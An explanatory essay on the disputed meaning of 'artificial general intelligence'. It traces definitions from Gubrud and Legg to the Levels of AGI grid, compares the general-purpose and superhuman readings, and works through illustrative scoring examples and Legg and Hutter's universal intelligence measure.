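# The Disagreement over What Artificial General Intelligence Means

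## Where the term came from and the two meanings it carries

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a name for artificial intelligence that can handle many different kinds of problems, as a person can, whereas most software handles only one. OpenAI exists to build it, and several of the largest technology companies are pursuing it too. The field has no agreed definition. Some people use the term for any program that gives a sensible answer to almost any question, while others reserve it for a machine that would match or beat the best human experts at nearly everything.

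The two uses came into conflict in September 2026, when OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said it had arrived. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had named a definition or a test. Other people who know the systems well disagreed. The journalist Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, who thinks a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet first. Ben Goertzel, who did more than anyone to spread the term, had been using Astra and found it fast but lacking a creative spark. Neither objection depends on a test result, so someone could accept every score that OpenAI published and still agree with Bach.

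Much the same thing had happened in 2023, when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an earlier model. According to Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, people largely agreed on what that model did but argued over whether it counted as AGI. Different definitions also explain much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will come, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), although real disputes about the facts remain.

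### Models, agents and scores

Narrow AI, the older and easier idea, means a program that does one job. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, list chess, medical diagnosis, driving and algebra as typical jobs, and grant that some programs do them extremely well. A large language model, the core of today's leading AI systems, is also trained at a basic level on one job, predicting the next word of a text. But skill at this carries over to a great many other tasks, because people can put almost any request into words.

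On its own, a language model only produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by letting it act repeatedly toward a goal that a person has set. At each step it does something like open a web page or run a program, then reads the result and picks the next step. The software that gives the model memory, tools and repeated attempts is called its harness.

Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The harness can greatly affect the score. On ARC-AGI-3, where an agent must explore unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning across requests.

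Scores also vary widely between subjects. A system with a jagged profile is far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. Aguilera Briones cites a set of tests modelled on the ones psychologists use for people. AI systems did well on them wherever stored knowledge helps but very badly at storing long-term memories, a combination that would be considered a medical condition in a person.

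Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. The term originally meant something different from AGI, and much of the confusion over AGI comes from people using the two terms interchangeably.

### Gubrud's definition of 1997

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about arms races. Mark Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, wrote mainly about self-replicating machines that could produce weapons so quickly that rival states would feel pressure to strike first. Near the end, the paper presents AI as another route to the same danger, a war economy that runs without people.

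Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations".

That sentence sets two requirements. The first is breadth, the range of tasks a system can handle, and Gubrud's examples run from managing a mine to flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. The second is level, or how the system compares with people. Gubrud defines level by complexity and speed, which is a little odd because these are properties of the machinery, and a machine could have plenty of both and still reason badly. He emphasises breadth. He wrote that what matters is that such systems can replace human brains at work, and that they need not be conscious or have any competence the job does not require.

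Gubrud also argued that the two demands go together. He reasoned that a computer that works through problems as a person does will not tire or get distracted. It has immediate access to databases and fast calculation, and its owners can copy it without a twenty-year education. Reproducing human intelligence would therefore probably mean surpassing human capability. If he was right, breadth and superhuman level would arrive more or less together, and one word could cover both. Early language models weaken this argument. They never tired, anyone with the files could copy them, and they would attempt almost any task, but they did many tasks worse than people.

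Later writers have blurred Gubrud's definition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes him as writing "any phase of operations", leaving out "industrial or military", and does not mention that he was defining the advanced kind of AGI. Without those words, Gubrud seems to require AI that can do every sort of human work. His definition covers industrial and military work, which is a lot but leaves out much of what people do. The table of definitions in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) has the full wording.

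### Legg's coinage, and its date

Gubrud's phrase did not catch on, and the field got its name separately. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title was too provocative because narrow AI is also real AI, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned some years later that Gubrud had used the term first.

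The editors avoided "strong AI", the term that the futurist Ray Kurzweil then used for roughly the same thing, for two reasons. Goertzel explains in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that its opposite, "weak AI", was a needlessly insulting label for a program like the chess champion Deep Blue, and that philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines that behave as if they have minds really do. "General intelligence" also recalled the g factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. So a comparison with human mental testing was part of the name's appeal from the start, even though the editors' definition left people out.

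Accounts of the year differ. Burnell and colleagues, with Legg himself among the co-authors, give 2001, while Goertzel gives "2002 or so". The phrase was in circulation among the book's contributors by the summer of 2002. *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), a chapter that appeared online on August 22, 2002, uses "AGI" throughout and gives the forthcoming book's title as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gives the same title. "Artificial General Intelligence" later replaced "Real AI" as the book's main title.

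The suggestion was probably made in 2001. A paper by the man who made it gives that year without qualification, and Goertzel's "or so" is consistent with it. Goertzel's account is also less reliable on dates, since it puts the book's publication in 2005, and Springer published it in 2007.

### What the founders were reacting against

The people who adopted the term thought AI had given up on its original ambition. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, quote Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, complaining that the field had only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". Goertzel had reached a similar view as a student. He took his doctorate in mathematics because the narrow AI of 1980s computer science departments did not interest him.

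Goertzel told Musser that anyone who talked about building thinking machines in the 1990s was taken for "a nutcase". In an earlier interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, he said he realised at the first AGI workshop, held in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, how many researchers had been keeping AGI projects quiet for fear of damaging their reputations. The first full conference followed in Memphis in 2008.

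Fast Company Middle East's *‘Godfather of AI’ says there isn’t a consensus* quotes Pei Wang, a Temple University researcher who helped organise the Memphis meeting, later describing the group's aim: "We don't want to build tools. We want to build a thinking machine." One common use of the term today would count a very versatile tool as AGI, but the founders were after something else.

They also wanted money. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that a main goal had been to attract funds or volunteers for his own projects. The conferences began after his collaborator Bruce Klein, whose chief interest was human immortality, failed to win over investors and decided to raise the profile of AGI first. Goertzel kept the meetings open to every technical approach, which probably helped the community grow but gave people little reason to define the term precisely. Aguilera Briones complains that "AGI" spread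 as a fundraising banner faster than anyone gave it testable content. Judging by Goertzel's account, that was also true in the early years.

### The definition of 2007

When the book came out, its editors defined an AGI system as one with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". It can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and it can learn to solve new problems that it did not know about when it was built.

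This definition doesn't mention people. It keeps a weaker version of Gubrud's requirement of breadth, drops his comparison with the brain, and adds self-control. It also extends learning, which for Gubrud meant acquiring general knowledge, to problems that are new to the system.

Voss's chapter shows how far below human level this circle was willing to start. Voss identifies general intelligence by the ability to acquire knowledge and skills, however few a system starts with. He places it on a continuum that includes dogs, and he describes a prototype "AGI system" meant to reach roughly animal-level ability, with language and abstract thought left for later.

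Yet Goertzel remembers the book as being about powerful AI with broad capabilities "at the human level and beyond". Human level was part of the ambition, although the definition didn't mention it. The founders saw nothing special about human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point", and expected machines to pass it on the way to superintelligence.

Most people no longer understand the term that way. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many who say "AGI" now mean what he would call superintelligence, while others are asking whether the machine is conscious or has a soul. Gubrud had explicitly set aside the question of consciousness.

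### The AI effect

Some of this drift comes from the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once machines have it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it in 2004 as a recurring feature of the field, and an older quip says that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Chess is the usual example. People treated it as a test of intellect until Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, after which critics said the machine had won by brute force. Reading printed text and recognising speech were also once core problems of AI, but came to be seen as ordinary engineering.

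Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the effect applies to AGI. In 2024 he said that people twenty years earlier would have agreed that systems like GPT-4 had general intelligence comparable to a human's, because their test was whether a system could answer more or less any question sensibly. "But now that AI can do that," he said, "people want to change the test."

Changing a test is sometimes the right response, though. Chess looked like good evidence of intelligence because people who play it well can also do many other things. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its success didn't show general ability, and it was reasonable to drop chess as a test. The case for changing the test is weaker when a system can answer questions on nearly any subject, because its breadth is obvious.

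Hinton's charge applies to anyone who once named question-answering as the test and has since proposed another, but not to people who use the 2007 definition. They could deny that GPT-4 is AGI because it lacks self-control or has difficulty learning after training, and their standard was in print long before the model existed.

### Two readings, and the parts of a definition

On the general-purpose reading, breadth alone makes a system AGI, even if it is a tool that acts only on instructions or does many of its tasks worse than a person would. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig took this view in 2023, when they wrote that AGI had already arrived because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

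Under the superhuman reading, AGI must match or beat the best humans at nearly everything. Hinton's usage falls between the two meanings. He means AI that is "at least as good as humans" at nearly all the cognitive things that humans do, and he calls anything better superintelligence.

Even Hinton's formula leaves open which humans he has in mind. Aguilera Briones finds gaps of this kind in any definition of the form "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", which does not settle which people, which tasks, or what help and effort each side may use. Spelled out, the points on which people differ are these:

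- how broad the system must be, and whether physical work is part of it;
- how well it must perform, and which people set the standard (the comparison group);
- whether it must already do the tasks or be able to learn them;
- whether the harness and outside tools count as part of the system;
- how to turn many scores into a single yes or no (the aggregation rule).

When a system is strong in some abilities and weak in others, whether it counts as AGI can depend entirely on how its scores are combined. A system with excellent mathematics and a poor memory could pass if the scores are averaged, but would fail if it had to pass every subject.

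## Breadth and level: general-purpose systems and superhuman ones

A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any person but can do almost nothing else. The first large language models had the opposite profile, and Musser calls them general but "barely articulate". Because a system can have one quality without much of the other, anyone defining AGI has to decide how much breadth and how high a level to require.

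### Measuring breadth and level separately

Psychologists have rarely had to separate breadth from level, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. This pattern is behind the g factor. But g describes how far scores rise and fall together across many people, so it doesn't measure how general a particular person or program is.

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, define a numerical measure of generality. They plot the share of test problems an agent solves at each difficulty *h* as a curve ψ(*h*). The agent's capability is the area under the curve, Ψ = ∫ψ(*h*) d*h*. Its generality is the reciprocal of the curve's spread, so it is highest when the agent solves every problem up to some difficulty and none beyond it. An agent that solves every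 easy problem and no hard ones is therefore fully general on this measure, even though its capability is low.

An example shows why difficulty matters. Two agents attempt six tasks, and both average 0.625. The first earns some credit on every task while the second scores zero on two, so the first looks more general. Sorting the problems by difficulty makes the second look more general, because it solves the easy problems consistently and fails on hard ones. The first misses problems at every difficulty, including every problem from one of the four subject areas.

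The team's measurements of real people and programs showed that generality and capability are different properties. On 25 letter-series puzzles, a human participant was more general than a computer program but less capable. On another benchmark, simple learning programs had about the same capability as a group of people but higher generality. Both tests cover a small range of problems, so they don't show whether AI as a whole is more or less general than people are.

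### The "Levels of AGI" grid

The best-known attempt to use both scales at once is a grid in *Position: Levels of AGI…*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023). Legg, who proposed the term AGI, is a co-author. The grid's rows are levels of performance, and its two columns separate narrow systems from general ones. The examples below come from the 2023 paper.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
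|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
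| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet; this would be superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues don't count the calculator as AI, so it doesn't appear among the superhuman systems. Their examples of narrow superhuman systems are programs like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists.

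From the Competent level upwards, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question. The median adult cannot translate Japanese, but a Competent system has to translate it as well as the median adult who knows the language. "Competent" is therefore much more demanding than "as good as the average person". Only the Emerging level compares systems with unskilled people.

A general system's rating depends on its performance on most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better on a few. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated the models Emerging AGI overall.

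They also place other people's definitions on the grid. The claim that AGI had arrived by 2023 fits the Emerging level. Legg's own earlier definition fits Competent, while OpenAI's, which requires outperforming humans at economically valuable work, fits Exceptional. Two people arguing over whether AGI exists may therefore have in mind levels three rows apart.

The weak point is the word "most", for which Morris and colleagues decline to name a percentage. They expect it to be very high but probably below 100%, because individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. Yet they also write that finding tasks people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level. Under that test, a few failures disqualify a system that passes nearly everything else. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General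 Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* similarly pointed out in 2024 that the paper doesn't specify which tasks to use or how many separate a narrow system from a general one. Morris replied that choosing the tasks was still "an active area of research", and Google DeepMind's follow-up by Burnell and colleagues proposes tests based on human cognitive abilities.

### An illustration: three invented systems

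The made-up scores below show how much depends on the rule. Each score is the percentile a system reaches among skilled adults in one of ten task areas, and 99 means the 99th percentile or higher.

| Task area | Steady | Jagged | Polymath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 60 | 99 | 99 |
| Mathematics | 55 | 99 | 99 |
| Programming | 55 | 99 | 99 |
| Science questions | 60 | 99 | 99 |
| Translation | 70 | 99 | 99 |
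| Legal research | 60 | 99 | 99 |
| Summarising documents | 65 | 99 | 99 |
| Interpreting images | 55 | 30 | 99 |
| Running a month-long project | 55 | 20 | 99 |
| Learning a new skill | 60 | 10 | 95 |

Here is how the three fare under four possible definitions of AGI, taking "most" to mean at least six areas out of ten.

| Rule | Steady | Jagged | Polymath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most areas at the median | AGI | AGI | AGI |
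| All areas at the median | AGI | not AGI | AGI |
| Most areas at the 99th percentile | not AGI | AGI | AGI |
| All areas at the 99th percentile | not AGI | not AGI | not AGI |

All three systems qualify under the easiest rule and none qualify under the hardest, although their scores are the same in both cases. The two rules in between give different results for Steady and Jagged. Someone who mainly wants an AI without serious gaps would choose Steady, which is better than half of skilled adults at everything, while someone who wants help with mathematics would choose Jagged.

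Jagged's level also depends on what "most" means, which is undefined. Jagged reaches the 99th percentile in seven areas. If "most" means 70%, it is an Exceptional AGI on the grid. If "most" means 80%, it drops to Emerging, because it doesn't reach the median in any other area. (This assumes it still matches an unskilled person in the other three.) Morris and colleagues leave open whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. If they were, Jagged would miss the Competent level whatever the percentage.

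### Breadth also comes in degrees

The grid has six levels of performance but only two of breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that breadth comes in degrees too. Their interest is in regulation. A specialised agent may do harm in its own field, whereas a general one can spread problems across many fields at once, so it matters how general an agent is. They propose a scale from G.0, for a system that can't do anything, to G.5:

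- G.1 is mastery of a single task. AlphaGo, which plays only Go, is here.
- G.2 is mastery of a closely related set of tasks. Waymo's driverless car is here.
- G.3 covers several domains that call for different abilities. They place both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model that could use tools, at this point.
- G.4 covers the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5 covers every human cognitive task.

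This improves on calling AlphaGo and a driverless car equally "narrow". But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't say how good a system has to be to have "mastery". They credit ChatGPT-3.5 with mastery of multiple domains, while Morris and colleagues rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as roughly equal to an unskilled person on most tasks.

Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, so a system's breadth depends on the target. Steady covers all ten areas if the target is the median and none if it is the 99th percentile. Breadth and level are independent in that a system can have one without the other, but nobody can say how broad a system is without first choosing a target level.

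If breadth is a matter of degree, there may be no obvious point at which a system becomes general, so people who believe that AGI has already arrived have to say where that point is.

### The general-purpose reading

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig agree that general intelligence calls for a scorecard with many dimensions, but they still see a real break between narrow systems and general ones. They distinguish the two by whether a system can do tasks beyond those its engineers trained it to do. A narrow system does the tasks its engineers had in mind, even if it was trained on many, since the engineers chose them all. The language models of 2023 could also do tasks that nobody had planned for. A user could describe a new task, or give a few examples, and the model would often do it competently.

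They argue that these models were already general in five respects: topics, kinds of task, media (such as text and images), languages, and the ability to pick up a new task from instructions. The novelist Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), makes the argument more briefly. Sloan considers "General" the key word in the term, because developers trained every earlier landmark system for one particular purpose.

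Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's best argument is a comparison with ENIAC, the 1945 machine that historians recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Although it was slow and unreliable and had very little memory, it counts as the first because people could program it, unlike its predecessors, to do many different kinds of calculation. The two writers expect later generations to see the models of 2023 in the same way, even though those models invented citations and made simple mistakes in arithmetic. They regard fixing every such flaw as a separate project, because it would mean building a superintelligence.

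Morris and colleagues reply that generality requires a minimum level of performance, so a model that can write programs and do mathematics but is often wrong is not yet general enough. This seems right. The ENIAC comparison works best for speed and memory, since a slow computer can still produce the right answer. A model that gets its sums wrong hasn't done the task, and it is odd to count a task towards a system's breadth when the system usually fails at it. However, the objection weakens as models improve, and it leaves open how much reliability would be enough.

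In early 2026, four academics at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that language models were already AGI by reasonable standards. Their version of the claim is more demanding than the bare general-purpose reading. According to Johnson, who described the essay for their university, they require strong performance within each domain as well as breadth.

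Chen and colleagues arrange the evidence in three tiers. The bottom tier is ordinary conversation and literacy, the kind of ability tested by the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The top tier consists of revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judged that the models had reached the first two tiers, and they don't require the third, since very few people reach it.

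They judge people and machines by the same standard, and argue that if individual humans have general intelligence despite their gaps and mistakes, so do language models. No person knows everything, does every task well, or is free of false memories and biases, but people remain the standard example of general intelligence. Chen thinks critics who demand perfection have confused general intelligence with superintelligence.

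Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that good results on many benchmarks are not the same as reliable, flexible competence. A benchmark isolates particular skills under controlled conditions, and developers can train their models on material that closely resembles it. They add that the right answers can come from the wrong process. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, including pictures they had never seen, but this did not show that they could reason flexibly about other things.

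The point about benchmarks is a serious problem for Chen and colleagues, because the same exam result can mean different things for a person and a machine. A person who passes a law exam probably has a range of related skills, since those usually go together in people. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who are on the other side of the argument, accept that this inference is weaker for a model whose developers have tuned it to the exam. So applying the same test to both may be less fair than it sounds.

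The point about process is less convincing on its own. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) raises a related objection and traces Chen and colleagues' conclusion to functionalism, a theory of mind based on how a system behaves. But Morris and colleagues deliberately define AGI by what a system can do, whatever happens inside it. For anyone who accepts that definition, an unusual internal process matters only if it makes the system fail on new tasks, and better tests can check for such failures.

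### The superhuman reading

The physicist Anthony Aguirre sets a much higher standard in *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*. His "full" AGI can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top human experts, learn new skills, and apply its knowledge in new domains. He also defines two weaker grades of general-purpose AI. "Human-competitive" AI performs at about the average human level, and his examples include Claude 3.5. "Expert-competitive" AI does most tasks as well as a human expert. Superintelligence, the grade above full AGI, outperforms the combined expertise of humanity.

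Aguirre acknowledges that no human has the abilities of full AGI, which would be those of a large group of top experts combined into one mind. Aguirre also sees two problems with the phrase "human level". People differ enormously in their ability at any given task, so there is no single human level. Intelligence also has many dimensions, so an AI that matches people on some of them will be far ahead or behind on others.

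Aguirre argues for such a high bar because he wants the names to mark the points at which AI's effects on society change. Full AGI could run a company or do original research without supervision, and could do any job that people do mainly by computer or telephone. An average generalist would not have the same effects on society.

Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, written in early 2026, gives a further reason to compare AI with experts. Todd points out that employers hire people who specialise in the job, rather than people at random. An AI that knows more law than a typical adult is not much use to a client who could hire a lawyer. Todd uses this to defend comparisons with skilled people, but it also supports Aguirre's position. If the same reasoning is applied to every occupation, AI must be compared with lawyers in law, accountants in accounting and so on. No individual can match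 all of them, so a standard that is fairly ordinary within each job is superhuman when applied to all jobs together.

The essay *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks* criticizes the standard implied when people describe AGI, as they often do, as AI that can do anything a human can do. Because some humans are geniuses, an AI would need genius to meet this standard. Almost every human would fail it, even though it appears to describe ordinary human ability. Critics can then call AGI a human-level milestone while insisting that current systems are nowhere near it.

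Aguirre treats full AGI as another name for superhuman general-purpose AI, so the objection to calling the standard "human level", though a good one, doesn't apply. The more serious problem is that the definition uses a word that people need for something else. Morris and colleagues apply "superintelligence" to any general system that outperforms every individual human. If such a system still fell short of humanity's combined expertise, they would call it a superintelligence and Aguirre would call it full AGI.

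### Todd's reason for drawing the line at human level

Todd prefers a cut-off between these two readings, at the human level. He accepts that breadth and level are both continuous and that any cut-off is partly arbitrary, but he thinks this is the natural one. In his view, an AI with a narrower range of abilities than a person will remain a tool that makes people more productive, as other technologies have. An AI that could do almost everything a person can could act as an independent agent, more like an addition to the workforce. Todd thinks that could lead to explosive economic growth or to humans losing control of their future.

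This argument is useful because it explains why the line matters. But a narrow system isn't always a tool. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Waymo's car as narrower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but more autonomous. The car does all the driving, rather than helping its passengers drive better. According to Morris and colleagues, greater capability makes greater autonomy possible but doesn't determine it, so the owners of a very capable general system could still choose to use it as a tool.

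Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would place the change earlier. They think "mere tool" already describes a general language model poorly, because the model has skills that neither its programmers nor its users imagined, and it can write new instructions for itself.

Todd's argument holds up better for the economy as a whole. Drivers who lose their work to driverless cars can look for other jobs, but if AI could do nearly everything, there would be few jobs left for people to move to. Even then, other large changes may come before AI reaches human-level breadth. Todd thinks AI could automate AI research before it can do most other jobs, and that this could speed up progress a great deal. Such a system would be enormously important but would not be AGI by his definition.

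### An illustration: above the median at everything

A person at "human level at everything" would be unusual, if human level means above the median. Suppose there are ten abilities, and being good at one makes a person no more likely to be good at another. Half of all people are above the median in any one ability, so the share above the median in all ten is one half multiplied by itself ten times, or 1 person in 1,024.

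Human abilities are correlated, so the true share is higher, by an amount that depends on how strong the correlations are. Suppose that scores are normally distributed and every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5. Each ability is then an equal mixture of a shared component *G* and a separate component *S*, and a person is above the median in it when *S* is greater than −*G*. The person is above the median in all ten when −*G* is the smallest of eleven independent draws from the same distribution, which has a 1 in 11 chance of happening. With a hundred abilities, the chance would be 1 in 101.

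So even with a fairly strong correlation, only one person in eleven would be above the median at everything. The grid's Competent level would be even harder to reach if it covered all tasks, because its percentiles include only people who have the skill. Few people would be better than half of all programmers, half of all accountants and half of all translators.

An AI that matched the median skilled person in every field would be worse than half the skilled people in each one, but hardly anyone could match it across all of them. Whether it counts as human-level or superhuman depends on whether it is compared with people one field at a time or across all fields together. The more tasks a definition includes, the fewer people meet it.

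### Why the two readings have merged

Musser observes that the idea of generality seems to have "fused" with that of superhuman intelligence. Some definitions now combine the two. One, collected in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describes AGI as performing all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans".

The arithmetic above is probably part of the reason, since people can start with a modest phrase like "human level at everything" and arrive at a standard that almost nobody meets. Uneven progress has a similar effect. If the developers of Jagged bring its three weak areas up to the median, it will match skilled people at everything and be at the 99th percentile or above in seven areas out of ten. When some abilities improve much faster than others, the strong ones will be well past human level by the time the weakest reaches it, so there may never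 be a system that is only about as good as a person at everything.

This fits Goertzel's view that the human level is an arbitrary point, since nothing about a machine makes it stop there. His view is also a reason to use separate words for matching people and surpassing them, even if the period between the two is short or they overlap. If the human level is arbitrary, it is not a good test of whether a system is general, and neither is a higher level. The definition that he and Pennachin published in 2007 didn't specify a level of ability.

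People may also confuse breadth with level because they picture intelligence as a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls this the linear model, which ranks all minds, human and artificial, from less to more intelligent. On that scale, becoming more general and becoming more capable are both just movement upwards. The model works roughly for people, whose abilities tend to correlate.

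For a while, a single score could capture most of the differences between AI models. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) reports an analysis by Krakauer of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, covering 2019 to 2025. Krakauer used principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding the combination of scores that best accounts for the differences between models. Until early 2024, one such combination could explain up to 92% of the differences. That share fell to about 64% as developers released models specialised in reasoning, which gained on some benchmarks at the expense of others.

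The paper concludes that building larger models has led to more specialisation instead of more generality, but that doesn't follow. Krakauer's figure, like g, describes a population, in this case of models, and it could fall even if every new model could do more kinds of task than the one before. The fall does show that a single ranking had become a poorer guide to what any particular model could do.

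## Doing tasks or learning them, and whether people are general

Anyone defining AGI has to decide whether it means already having skills or being good at acquiring them. A test score measures what a system can do when tested. A bookkeeper with thirty years' experience will keep better accounts than a bright student, but the student might catch up within a year or two, and could have learned pharmacy or Portuguese instead.

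*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing definitions by whether they concern doing tasks or learning them, and by scope. The scope can be anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or anything important that people can do. OpenAI's definition, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, is about doing tasks. The definition Goertzel and Pennachin published in 2007 is partly about learning, since it covers problems a system did not know about when its designers built it.

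### Why skill can be misleading

The disagreement is older than the term AGI. In 1968 Marvin Minsky defined AI as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, was closer to the view that machines should handle tasks they have never seen and nobody has prepared them for. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet contrasts the two views and takes McCarthy's side.

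Skill at chess is a sign of wider ability in a person, but it was not in Deep Blue. Chollet's explanation is that a person has to learn the game, whereas developers can give a machine skill by building in knowledge of the task by hand or by supplying unlimited training data. His extreme case is a lookup table that stores a huge number of game situations with a good move for each, and treats any new situation like the nearest stored one. With enough data, the table could play any video game well, but adding data would not make it any better at dealing with something really new.

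Chollet gives the same answer to complaints about the AI effect. In his view, the intelligence behind Deep Blue belonged to the engineers who built it, and the program was only its product. He accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when people only want a particular task done. A company that needs its accounts done has no reason to care how the software learned to do them, but learning matters when nobody can list the tasks in advance.

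### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The most ambitious formal definition came from Shane Legg, who had proposed the name AGI a few years earlier, and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, boil down dozens of earlier definitions to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then put each part of that phrase into mathematics:

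Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent. Given everything it has observed, done and received so far, it produces a probability for each possible next action. It could be a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, such as a game. After each action it returns an observation and a reward. Nobody tells the agent the rules, so it has to learn them from what happens.
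- Σ means adding up over all the environments in a set that Legg and Hutter call E. The set contains every environment that a computer could simulate, including ones that involve chance, as long as the total reward cannot exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
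- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

Unequal weighting is unavoidable, because no one can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter base theirs on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. The natural continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next. If simple environments carry more weight, agents that expect simple patterns will do better on average.

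As a toy case, suppose there are only two environments, chess and one I'll call Switch, where the agent receives a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. Suppose the shortest description of Switch takes 3 bits and that of chess takes 10, though real descriptions would be much longer. Switch then has a weight of 1/8, or 0.125, and chess has a weight of 1/1,024, or about 0.001.

| Agent | Reward in Switch | Reward in chess | Universal intelligence |
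|---|---|---|---|
| Chess specialist | 0 | 1 | 0.0010 |
| Simple learner | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1125 |
| Both abilities | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1135 |

The simple learner, which can't play chess at all, scores over a hundred times as much as the specialist. Legg and Hutter reach a similar conclusion about real systems, ranking Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have worked, because Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns outside chess.

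That seems right as a judgement about breadth, but in the same example, mastering chess oddly adds less to an agent's score than raising its reward in Switch from 0.90 to 0.91. Very simple environments dominate the total, and most of what people would want from an AGI barely affects it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force, since a good rule for choosing between explanations may not be a good rule for deciding which environments matter.

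Nobody can compute Υ exactly. To find K(μ), one would have to rule out every program shorter than the best one found so far. Some of those programs run for a very long time and others never stop, and no general method can tell them apart. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning estimates can approach the true value with more computation, but nobody can know how close they are. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a measure that also accounts for running time.

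K also depends on the choice of reference computer. Legg and Hutter expect the difference to be small for any reasonable choice. But a difference of ten bits in K changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand, so the choice could affect which of two agents scores higher.

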